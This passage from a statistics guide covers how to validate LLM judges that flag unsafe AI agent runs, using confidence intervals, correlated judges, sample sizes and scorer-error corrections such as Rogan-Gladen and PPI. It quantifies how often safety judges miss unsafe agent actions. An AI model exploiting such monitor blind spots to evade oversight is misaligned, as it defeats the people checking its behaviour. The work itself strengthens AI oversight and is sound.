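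A random sample of 100 runs, with only about ten unsafe ones, is also too small to estimate the judge's sensitivity. In the test, every record has two human labels as well as the judge's, whereas a benchmark usually relies on the judge alone. If the judge and the annotators share a bias, the test won't reveal it, because their labels will agree. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that every test based on human labels has this limitation.

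### Why more judges do not replace people

Since human labels are expensive, a team might ask several LLM judges instead and treat their agreement as confirmation. Patel and colleagues had three models from different companies grade the same answers, and all three ranked the tested models in the same order. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the three does the grading, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is right, because the judges may make the same mistakes.

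Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. They had 32 models label 1,000 items from each of three datasets about inference, for example whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already labelled each item. They counted a model's label as wrong if it differed from the most common human label, and estimate that the 32 judges are worth only about two independent votes on each dataset.

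A standard formula for correlated votes shows how this happens. If k judges are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 32 judges, two effective votes correspond to a correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, even 1,000 judges would be worth only about 2.1 effective votes, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

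Li and colleagues also compared the mix of labels from the 32 judges with the mix from the 100 people. The judges' mix was about as close to the 100 people's mix as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people would be. Li and colleagues projected that the 32 judges had already reached 94% to 96% of what an unlimited number of similar judges could achieve.

These were short texts rather than agent runs, and the overlap may differ when judges read long transcripts. TraceDance gives some evidence from agents. Its panel of three judges matched people on 81.0% of verdicts, only slightly more often than the best single judge, at 79.8%. All three judges were more lenient than people, so averaging their scores could not remove the leniency.

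Choosing judges whose errors differ helps. In panels of five and seven judges, Li and colleagues swapped up to two of the most accurate models for less accurate ones that made different mistakes. Panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the diversity of the panel's errors by at least a quarter. But they needed human labels to find out which judges made different mistakes.

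## How precise a study of a few hundred records is

If the hypothetical team had used another 300 runs of the same agent, it would have got slightly different figures, even with the same judge and annotators. Many researchers report no confidence interval to account for this variation. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

Claims about only the labelled runs need no interval, because they are plain counts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat their main results this way in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They test phone-operating agents at risky moments, such as a payment screen, and report exact rates for a fixed set of 684 moments. But the invented team needs intervals for any claim about runs outside its 300.

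### An interval for a share

Agreement rate, sensitivity, specificity and precision are all shares of a set of records. The simplest interval for a share p of n records is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when n is small or p is close to 0% or 100%. For a judge that is right on 37 of 38 records, the interval runs from 92% to 102%.

The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It contains every true value that could plausibly have produced the observed result. If the judge's true sensitivity were 52%, samples of 30 unsafe runs would scatter around 52% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and the observed 70% would lie 1.96 standard deviations above it. If the true sensitivity were 83%, the standard deviation would be 6.8 points, and 70% would lie 1.96 standard deviations below it. Those two values are the ends of the 95% interval. In general, with z = 1.96,

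centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

half-width = z / (1 + z² / n) × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)

For the judge's sensitivity, the centre is 0.677 and the half-width 0.156. The centre is a little below 0.70 because the formula pulls small samples towards 50%. The other shares in the running example work the same way:

| | Records | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 282 of 300 | 94% | 91–96% |
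| Specificity | 261 of 270 | 96.7% | 94–98% |
| Sensitivity | 21 of 30 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Precision | 21 of 30 | 70% | 52–83% |

The sensitivity estimate comes from only 30 unsafe runs, so the judge might miss anywhere from 170 to 480 of the agent's next 1,000 unsafe runs.

Precision improves slowly with sample size. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so halving the width takes about four times as many records.

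### Intervals for κ and the bootstrap

κ is not a share, so Wilson's formula doesn't apply. A rough interval comes from dividing the uncertainty in the agreement rate by 1 minus chance agreement:

κ ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 300) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67 ± 0.15

This gives a range of 0.52 to 0.82, so the judge's agreement with people could be anything from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. The calculation is approximate because it treats the chance agreement of 82% as exact, although the team estimated it from the same labels.

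The bootstrap avoids this shortcut by resampling, as AltRA-Test does. A computer draws 300 runs at random from the team's 300, allowing repeats, and calculates κ for the new sample. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. One sample might contain 22 unsafe runs and another 38, so κ varies between samples. The method works for almost any statistic, including those with no convenient formula.

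Tang and colleagues measured how well two experts agreed on whether an agent's next action was safe, unsafe or neither, and used a bootstrap to calculate intervals for κ. On 158 representative outputs, κ was 0.78, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.87. On 40 borderline outputs, κ was 0.75, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.91. The second interval is nearly twice as wide, as expected with about a quarter as many outputs, and is too wide to show whether borderline outputs are harder to agree on.

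The bootstrap draws only from the records in the study. If the judge had caught all 30 unsafe runs, every redrawn sample would also show a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval would have zero width. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. This warning can apply even to a study with 300 records, because its estimate of sensitivity may rest on only 30 of them.

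### When the scorer makes no errors

A judge that catches all 30 unsafe runs could still miss some in future. The question is how high its true miss rate could be without a miss turning up among the 30. If the miss rate is e, the chance of seeing no misses in n unsafe runs is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

e = 3 / n

By the rule of three, zero errors in 300 records are consistent with a true error rate of up to 1%, and zero in 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. This limit is one-sided, with all of the 5% risk above it, because an error rate can't be below zero. Wilson's two-sided interval goes slightly higher, to 1.3% and 11%.

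The rule matters most when each labelled record represents many others. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, one annotator overturned none of the judge's 76 safe verdicts, so by that annotator's labels the judge's sensitivity on the main safety-trained model was 100%. But zero in 76 allows an error rate of up to about 4% among safe verdicts, and the judge called 91% of that model's replies safe. At a 4% error rate, the unsafe replies it missed would make up 3.6% of all replies, compared with the 8.4% it caught, and its sensitivity would be 70%.

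### Records that resemble each other

All of these formulas assume that records are independent, but in agent studies they often are not. Researchers commonly run an agent several times on each task. If a task has an ambiguous policy, the judge may make the same mistake on every run, so the repeat runs add little information.

The formula that reduced 32 LLM judges to about two effective votes also works for records. If each task contributes m runs, and the correlation between the judge's errors on two runs of the same task is ρ, then

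design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of records = number of records / design effect

Suppose the team's 300 runs were five runs of each of 60 tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The interval for the agreement rate widens from 91–96% to 89–97%. The effective number of records would range from 300 if the correlation were 0 to 60 if it were 1.

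The sensitivity estimate may lose more or less precision than this, depending on how the unsafe runs are spread across tasks. If the 30 unsafe runs come from 30 different tasks, they are practically independent. If they are all five runs from each of six tasks, the same correlation makes them equivalent to about 14 independent unsafe runs, and the interval widens to 44% to 88%. Reporting the number of tasks that produced unsafe runs would let readers see which case applies.

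Labelling more runs of the same tasks adds little precision. Ten runs of each of the 60 tasks would double the labelling but raise the effective number of records only from 136 to 162, and even an unlimited number of runs would not raise it above 200. Using the original 300 labels on 300 different tasks would give a more precise estimate than either.

The team can bootstrap whole tasks to account for the correlation between runs of the same task without knowing it in advance. Each resample draws 60 tasks with replacement and includes all runs of each task drawn. The interval then widens to reflect the correlation in the data.

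### Two hundred score pairs from 50 turns

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to score every turn of an agent's run on four dimensions: whether the turn served the goal, how efficient it was, how well it used information, and whether the agent checked its results. Three experts scored 50 turns, two from each of 25 tasks. Wu and colleagues describe these as 200 score pairs. They report an overall correlation of 0.91 between the judge's scores and the experts' average, but give no interval for it.

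The 200 pairs are not independent. The judge gives all four scores in one response, though its prompt instructs it not to let one overall impression influence them all. If it misreads a turn, several scores may be wrong together. Across the benchmark, scores on different dimensions correlate at 0.49 to 0.67. These correlations make shared errors plausible, but they are between scores, not between the judge's errors, so they can't be used directly in the design effect formula. The two turns from each task may also share errors.

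A correlation of 0.91 has a confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 with 200 independent pairs, 0.85 to 0.95 with 50, and 0.81 to 0.96 with 25, the number of pairs if each task counts only once. Even with 25 pairs, the judge's scores clearly follow the experts'. Small differences between correlations are less certain. With 50 turns, the correlation is 0.92 for goals (interval 0.87–0.96) and 0.89 for checking results (0.81–0.93), so the gap could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that checking is more subjective.

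### Resampling whole families

A safer calculation comes from Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*. Their benchmark groups related tasks into families of four: an ordinary harmless task, one that looks risky but is allowed, one that looks routine but is forbidden, and one that is openly harmful. To check the families, four annotators each answered the same questions about 100 of them. Yang and colleagues compared every pair of annotators, which gives six comparisons per question for each family. On the three questions about whether the tasks in a family share a setting, the annotators agreed in 1,659 of 1,800 comparisons (92.2%).

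If those 1,800 comparisons were independent, the interval would be 90.8–93.3%. Yang and colleagues instead drew whole families, each with all its annotators and answers, and got 89.5–94.8%. This interval is about twice as wide, so the comparisons give roughly the precision of 400 independent ones.

Another of their checks shows why. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a task was safe in 1,791 of 1,800 comparisons. When four people answer a yes-or-no question, a single dissenter produces three disagreements, one with each of the others, and a two-to-two split produces four. The nine disagreements must therefore come from three questions with one dissenter each.

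Yang and colleagues also compared an LLM judge's scores for the agent's helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, with people's scores. The two were within one point in 1,798 of 1,976 cases, or 91.0%. A bootstrap that kept together all scores from one model's attempt at one family gave an interval of 89.5–92.4%. Treating the scores as independent would have given 89.6–92.2%, so grouping them made little difference. Grouping could matter more than this comparison shows, because the bootstrap still treated two models' attempts at the same family as separate, and a confusing family could cause the judge to make errors on both.

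The interval also does not account for uncertainty in the human scores. When several people scored the same attempts for helpfulness, their scores were within one point of each other only 68.2% of the time. Scoring more attempts would narrow the interval around 91.0% but would not make the human scores more reliable.

### Many metrics and small subgroups

A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. A paper with ten metrics has ten chances for that to happen. If the ten intervals are independent, the chance that at least one misses is

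1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Metrics scored on the same runs are usually correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true value but makes misses more likely to occur together. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of metrics, which gives 99.5% intervals for ten metrics. The interval for the judge's sensitivity would then widen from 52–83% to 45–87%. A team needs this correction if it claims that all ten metrics are sound, but the correction is too strict for a reader who cares about only one metric and chose it before seeing the results.

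Singling out metrics after seeing their results is the more serious problem. If ten metrics each have a true sensitivity of 80% and are each tested on 30 positive records, the best-looking one will show about 90% on average and the worst-looking one about 68%. A team that reads these results as strengths and weaknesses will be mistaking chance for real differences. If it rewrites the prompt for the worst metric, that metric will probably improve on the next sample even if the new prompt is no better.

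Comparing subgroups carries the same risk, with even fewer records in each. If the invented team divides its runs equally among returns, exchanges and cancellations, each group has about ten unsafe runs. If the judge catches nine of ten in returns, the interval for its catch rate is 60% to 98%. If it catches five of ten in cancellations, the interval is 24% to 76%. The team could not conclude from these results that the judge is better at returns than at cancellations. It could reasonably use the difference to decide which runs to label next, and then use those runs to test whether the judge is better at returns.

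### A close look at AURA-Eval

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how much a result depends on which records it covers. The benchmark stops an agent's run at a risky point, such as a request to shut down a computer with unsaved work, and asks a model for its next thought and action. LLM judges then decide how well the thought recognises the risk, what type of action the model took, and whether the action was safe. To validate the judges, three people labelled each of 243 items without seeing the judges' verdicts. Each item covered one of the three questions.

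On action safety, the majority verdict of five judges matched the human label on 66 of 84 items. That is 78.6%, with a Wilson interval from 68.7% to 86.0%. The result looks quite different once the items are divided by how far the judges agreed among themselves:

| Judges' votes | Matched people | Agreement rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 37 of 38 | 97.4% | 86–99.5% |
| Split | 29 of 46 | 63.0% | 49–75% |
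| All | 66 of 84 | 78.6% | 68.7–86.0% |

The two groups' intervals don't overlap, so this difference is very unlikely to be luck. When the judges split, their majority may be no better than a coin toss. A team could accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to people, although getting 37 of 38 right is still consistent with an error in about one of every seven unanimous verdicts.

Shang and colleagues deliberately sampled both unanimous and split items, so the overall 78.6% reflects the mix they chose. If the judges had been unanimous on 80% of items, the same agreement rates on unanimous and split items would give an overall rate of 90.5%. The interval from 68.7% to 86.0% doesn't include that figure because it covers only chance variation from drawing items with the original mix.

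The interval may also be slightly too narrow, because some of the 84 items may be variants of the same run. Shang and colleagues built the benchmark's 1,249 items from 157 original runs. When they compare unsafe rates between conditions, they resample whole original runs to account for this, but the interval for the 66 matches is a plain Wilson interval. The effect is probably small, since 84 items spread over so many runs will not often share one.

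Exclusions matter more for risk recognition, another of the three questions. Shang and colleagues left out 17 items on which no verdict had the most votes. Of these, 16 concerned risk recognition, which has four possible levels, and none concerned action safety. The judges matched people on 45 of the remaining 66 risk recognition items, or 68.2%, with an interval of 56–78%. If the 16 ties count as errors, the figure is 45 of 82, or 55%, which is below the interval. Leaving them out is defensible because the benchmark also drops outputs without a majority, but the 68.2% therefore covers only verdicts that the benchmark would keep.

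Finally, the five judges did not score the benchmark. Shang and colleagues used the same 243 items to choose a cheaper panel of three for that, which agreed with people on 74.7% of the items where it reached a verdict, over all three questions. Choosing a panel on its own test items usually inflates its measured agreement, but they rejected a trio that scored 78.4%, partly because it left more ties, so the inflation is probably slight here. The more practical problem is that the interval for action safety applies to the five-judge panel rather than the one that produced the benchmark's results.

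### How many records to label

A team can turn the formulas round and ask how many records it needs for a given precision. If it expects a share of about p and wants to know it to within d either way, the simple interval gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity near 90%, to within five points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. Those are 138 unsafe runs. At a prevalence of 10%, the team would have to label some 1,380 random runs to find them:

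| Expected sensitivity | Within | Unsafe runs | Random runs at 10% prevalence | Random runs at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 90% | 5 points | 138 | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| 70% | 5 points | 323 | 3,230 | 16,150 |

Measuring a mediocre judge takes more labels than measuring a good one, because a share near 50% varies more from sample to sample. A team that doesn't know what share to expect can plan for 50%, which requires 384 unsafe runs for a margin of error of five percentage points.

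By contrast, estimating an agreement rate of about 94% to within five points takes only 87 random runs. This is one reason a study of 100 records can look adequate when it is far too small to estimate sensitivity precisely.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts took 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, labeling 300 runs takes 54 hours and labeling 1,380 takes 248. A balanced sample needs far fewer labels if the team has an easy way to find unsafe runs, with the drawbacks described earlier. Dependence between runs increases the number needed. If unsafe runs come in groups of five from the same task, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the team needs about 304 unsafe runs instead of 138.

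The number of unsafe runs in a random sample varies by chance. A team that labels 1,380 runs at 10% prevalence could easily find 120 or 155 unsafe ones. The team also has to guess the prevalence beforehand. A pilot of 100 runs would give a rough estimate, and the team can keep those labels in the final sample if it doesn't use them to change the judge or the labelling rules.

### Refuting a claim and confirming it

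The sample sizes above are for estimating sensitivity closely. Refuting a strong but false claim can take far fewer records. Suppose a company says that its judge catches at least 95% of unsafe runs. If that is true, a sample of 20 unsafe runs will contain at most one miss on average, and four or more less than 2% of the time. Four misses are therefore good evidence against the claim. If the judge's true sensitivity is 70%, 89% of such samples will contain at least four misses. If 10% of runs are unsafe, finding 20 unsafe runs takes a random sample of about 200.

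Confirming the same claim takes many more runs. By the rule of three, the judge would have to catch every one of about 60 unsafe runs before the team could rule out a miss rate above 5%. A judge that catches 98% of unsafe runs has only about a 30% chance of catching all 60. To give that judge about an 80% chance of passing, the team would need 234 unsafe runs and would have to allow up to six misses. Finding that many unsafe runs would take about 2,340 random runs, nearly 12 times as many as refuting the claim took.

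A strong claim about a judge leaves little room for errors, so a few misses are enough to contradict it. A few successes do little to confirm it, because a mediocre judge would produce them too. But a small sample can reliably refute a claim only when the claim is far off. If the judge's true sensitivity is 92%, a sample of 20 unsafe runs will contain fewer than four misses 93% of the time, and the study will fail to refute the false claim.

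The invented team can act on its study even though the study is small. The interval of 52–83% is too wide to show whether the judge misses a sixth of unsafe runs or nearly half. But it excludes 90%, so the team already has reason not to rely on the judge alone to catch unsafe runs, and can start improving the judge before paying for another thousand labels.

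## Correcting reported scores for scorer error

The invented team may still want to publish an unsafe rate for its agent while it improves the judge. Suppose the judge flagged 500 of another 5,000 runs that nobody has labelled. The team could publish a rate of 10%, and with so many runs the 95% interval would be only ±0.8 points. That interval accounts for chance variation in which runs the agent produced, but not for the judge's errors, which the team can estimate from its 300 labelled runs.

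### What a raw score measures

Let θ be the true unsafe rate, meaning the share of runs that people would call unsafe if they labelled them all. The judge flags 70% of unsafe runs and 3.3% of safe ones, so on average its raw rate will be

raw rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

= 0.033 + 0.667 × θ

| True unsafe rate | 0% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected raw rate | 3.3% | 4.7% | 10% | 30% |

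The raw rate equals the true rate only when misses and false alarms cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the true rate equals the false alarm rate divided by the sum of the false alarm and miss rates. For the invented judge, that is 0.033 / 0.333, or 10%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 10% and too low when it is above.

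Raw rates also understate changes. The change in the raw rate is the true change multiplied by 0.667, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known to statisticians as Youden's J. If a new version of the agent cuts the true unsafe rate fivefold, from 10% to 2%, the raw rate falls only by about half, from 10% to 4.7%.

Scoring more runs does not remove the judge's bias. At a true rate of 2%, 5,000 runs would give a raw rate of about 4.7% ± 0.6 points. That interval excludes the true rate, even though the judge would agree with people on 96% of the runs. In simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues found that intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

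### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a corrected rate:

θ = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It corrects a raw rate of 4.7% to 2% and one of 30% to 40%, and leaves the team's 10% unchanged.

The formula can return impossible values. If the judge flagged 2% of runs, the corrected rate would be −2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that no true rate could have produced that raw rate with those error rates. Here the problem is probably the specificity, which was estimated from the labels at 96.7% but could be 98%, and may differ in the new runs. A team that rounds the result up to 0% should also report the negative value, since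 it is a sign that something in the correction is wrong.

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and Lee and colleagues give a variance with one term for each. Let n be the number of scored runs, m₀ the number that people labelled safe and m₁ the number they labelled unsafe. Then

variance = [raw × (1 − raw) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

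For the invented team, the three terms in the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which 5,000 runs the agent produced | 0.000018 | 10% |
| Specificity, estimated from 270 safe runs | 0.000097 | 52% |
| Sensitivity, estimated from 30 unsafe runs | 0.000070 | 38% |

The variance terms add up to 0.000185. Dividing by 0.667² gives 0.000415, and the interval is 1.96 times the square root of that, or ±4.0 points. The interval around the team's 10% therefore runs from about 6% to 14%, nearly five times as wide as the raw interval. Scoring an unlimited number of runs would remove only the first term and leave ±3.8 points.

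The team knows the judge's sensitivity much less precisely than its specificity, but sensitivity adds less to the width of the interval here because only a tenth of the runs are unsafe. Which of the two adds more depends on θ. With the same 300 labels, the interval would be ±3.3 points at a corrected rate of 2%, nearly all of it from specificity, and ±10.2 points at a corrected rate of 40%, nearly all of it from sensitivity.

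A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows that a small set of labels can cause most of the uncertainty in a corrected score. In a study of 225 pregnant women, 5.3% tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, because the study that checked the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

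These intervals assume that estimates follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with so few labels. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly for this reason. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each kind of label, and about two of each to the scored runs. It gives the team a range of 6.0% to 14.3%, which extends slightly further above the estimate than below it.

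### When the human labels alone do better

The team could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Annotators labeled 30 of the 300 randomly drawn runs unsafe, which gives an estimate of 10% ± 3.4 points. This interval is narrower than the ±4.0 points from correcting the judge's scores on the 5,000 runs.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score beats human labels alone, assuming many labels and unlimited scored runs. In the easiest case, when half the records are positive, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both. By their formula, it needs about 93% when 10% are truly positive, and 98% when 2% are.

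They placed seven language models on this map using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. None was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction also traded bias for noise in rankings. Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by win rate on 100 random splits of the data, reserving a tenth of the labels for the correction. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, raw scores never matched the full ranking from human votes, while corrected scores matched it in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1 as judge, raw scores matched it in 86% of splits and corrected scores in only 46%. When they reserved 40% of the labels, corrected scores matched it in 75% of splits and raw scores in 61%.

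### Prediction-powered inference

Another method makes better use of the same data. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. The team takes the judge's average on the 5,000 runs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the 300 labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on the 5,000 + (people's rate on the 300 − judge's rate on the 300)

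= 10% + (10% − 10%) = 10%

If the judge had wrongly flagged only three safe runs instead of nine, it would have flagged 24 of the 300 runs, while people flagged 30. The team would then add two percentage points to the judge's rate on the 5,000.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance. With D for the share of records on which people and the judge disagree, and m for the number of labelled runs, it is

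variance = raw × (1 − raw) / n + (D − (θ − raw)²) / m

= 0.000018 + 0.06 / 300 = 0.000218

The interval is ±2.9 points, compared with ±3.4 from the labels alone. It is narrower because the human label and the verdict agree on 282 of the 300 runs. The difference between them is zero on those runs, so the differences vary less from run to run than the labels do.

With a poor judge the differences vary more than the labels, and plain PPI makes things worse. A judge that flagged 10% of runs at random would disagree with people on 18% of them, and the interval would widen to ±4.9. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

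estimate = people's rate on the 300 + λ × (judge's rate on the 5,000 − judge's rate on the 300)

At λ = 0 the judge drops out, and at λ = 1 this is plain PPI. For yes-or-no labels, the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the best weight comes down to

λ = n / (n + m) × (precision − share of unflagged runs that are unsafe)

= 5,000 / 5,300 × (0.70 − 0.033) = 0.63

A flag raises the chance that a run is unsafe from 3.3% to 70%, so an extra flag is evidence of about two thirds of an extra unsafe run. With this weight the team's interval narrows to ±2.6:

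| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate on 5,000 runs | 10% | ±0.8, but ignores the judge's errors |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | ±4.0 |
| 300 human labels alone | 10% | ±3.4 |
| PPI | 10% | ±2.9 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 10% | ±2.6 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with many records and labels drawn at random from the runs being scored, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that the best-weighted PPI++ does at least as well as any other standard method for yes-or-no labels. Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the 300 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the share of those labels that were unsafe, 30 out of 300, which is itself an estimate of θ.

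The gap widens as judges get weaker, because Rogan–Gladen divides by Youden's J. Chen and colleagues simulated judges with 60% sensitivity and specificity and found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. They then tested both methods on real votes for three pairs of chat models, with between 41 and 49 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 100, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, agreed poorly with the voters. By the effective-label formula below, even the best of them added only about as much information as ten more votes, so most of the information still came from people.

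PPI also works on graded scores without modification. The lenient judge from the earlier example scores every run one point too high, so the average human-minus-judge difference is −1 on any sample of labels, and adding it to the judge's average removes the whole error. Rogan–Gladen needs a table of how often the judge gives each grade to runs of each true grade, which requires enough labels for every grade. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with six grades and 200 labels, the judge put 312 of 1,000 papers in a category that truly held 250. The correction reduced the count to 265 but raised the standard error from about 2 papers to 12.

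### When the labels come from other runs

PPI requires the labelled runs to be a random sample from the same population as the scored runs. Its estimate is then unbiased even if the judge's errors depend on a run's length, topic or anything else, because the labelled runs are subject to the same errors at the same rates. PPI++ is also unbiased if the team fixes the weight in advance, and very nearly unbiased if the team estimates the weight from a reasonable number of labels.

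Lee and colleagues object that teams often can't meet this requirement. Labels are expensive, so a team collects them once, while new runs keep arriving with a different share of positives. They argue that the judge's sensitivity and specificity should be more stable than the mix of runs, since its model and prompt stay the same. Rogan–Gladen uses only those two rates from the labelled runs, so it still works when the mix changes.

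Suppose the next 5,000 runs come from difficult customers and 40% are unsafe, while the judge's error rates stay the same. It flags 30%. The team applies each method with its old 300 labels:

| Method | What must be the same in old and new runs | Estimate (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The unsafe rate | 10% |
| PPI | The average difference between people and judge | 30% |
| PPI++ | Roughly, the precision and the share of unflagged runs that are unsafe | 23% |
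| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 40% |

PPI++ does worse than the uncorrected 30% because its weight pulls the estimate towards the old human rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% in the scored records and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled ones. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

Their argument is sound if the error rates stay constant, but an unchanged prompt doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the unsafe runs from difficult customers are also subtler, and the judge catches only half of them. It then flags 22% of the new runs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction raises this to 28%, well short of the true 40%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style may affect a judge, and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses, which requires enough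 labels in every group.

Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that dividing by Youden's J magnifies any mismatch between the old error rates and the new ones. If the invented judge's false alarm rate is one point higher in the new runs than estimated from the labels, a corrected rate of 10% is about 1.4 points too high. For a judge with a J of 0.2, it would be 4.5 points too high. Fiedler adds that PPI++ needs labels from the model being scored, whereas Rogan–Gladen can in principle reuse one set of labels for several models if the judge's error rates are the same for each.

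A team that can label a fresh random sample of the runs it is reporting on should do so and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is a fallback for when only old labels exist. Even then, a few dozen new labels would help show whether the old error rates still hold.

Two earlier cautions apply to both methods. A team that runs each task several times should bootstrap whole tasks, in both the labelled and the scored runs. Any errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected rate.

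### Dividing labels between safe and unsafe runs

Because Rogan–Gladen doesn't depend on the mix of labelled runs, a team can choose the mix that gives the shortest interval. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio is about

safe / unsafe = (1 / raw rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

= 9 × √(0.033 / 0.30) = 3

The invented team should therefore label 225 safe runs and 75 unsafe ones. This would give an interval of ±3.7 points, compared with ±4.0 for the 270 safe and 30 unsafe runs it drew and ±4.2 for an equal split. At a raw rate of 30%, the ratio of safe to unsafe labels falls to about 0.8, so unsafe runs would make up slightly more than half of the labels.

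The team needs the judge's error rates to calculate the ratio, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten safe and ten unsafe records. The pilot can be rough. For example, if the judge flagged seven of ten unsafe records and cleared all ten safe ones, their procedure would recommend 245 safe and 55 unsafe records, and the interval would be almost the same.

Finding the unsafe runs is harder. A random sample would need about 750 labels to supply 75 of them, and those labels would give an interval of ±2.1 without any judge. Choosing the mix of safe and unsafe runs therefore helps only when the team already has unsafe runs, for example from an earlier study, and those may not resemble the new ones. The team would also have to reweight the resulting sample before using it for PPI.

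### How many labels a judge is worth

Arawjo expresses the benefit of PPI++ as an effective number of labels, meaning how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, m the number of labelled records and N the total, labelled and unlabelled, then

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m / N))

In the running example ρ is 0.67, the same as κ, because people and the judge call equally many runs unsafe. So ρ² is 0.444 and

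effective labels = 300 / (1 − 0.444 × (1 − 300 / 5,300)) = 517

The judge saves the team about 217 labels, or about 39 hours of labeling at the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts. Scoring more runs would add little, since even an unlimited number would raise the total only to 540.

Arawjo derives two rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4, which corresponds to a κ near 0.6 and makes each human label count for about 1.5. It isn't worth using when ρ² is below about 0.2, or a κ near 0.43, because the gain averaged only 6% in the worst setting he tested. The benefit also depends on the number of human labels. With 30 labels and 300 scored records, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

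The invented judge is just above the upper threshold at a true unsafe rate of 10%. At 2%, with the same error rates, its κ is 0.40 and its ρ² is just under 0.2, so under these rules the team should discard it. That seems too strict for a team that already has 300 labels and 5,000 scored runs. The formula gives 368 effective labels, and labeling another 68 runs by hand would take about 12 hours. But 300 random runs would contain only about six unsafe ones, too few to estimate the judge's weight well. Arawjo calls the thresholds rules of thumb and tells researchers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks in their own setting.

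His other advice concerns how to collect the labels:

- Draw the records for labelling at random, separately for each condition under comparison.
- Label at least 30 per condition, and never fewer than 15.
- Tune the judge on other records.
- Apply the correction however high the agreement is.

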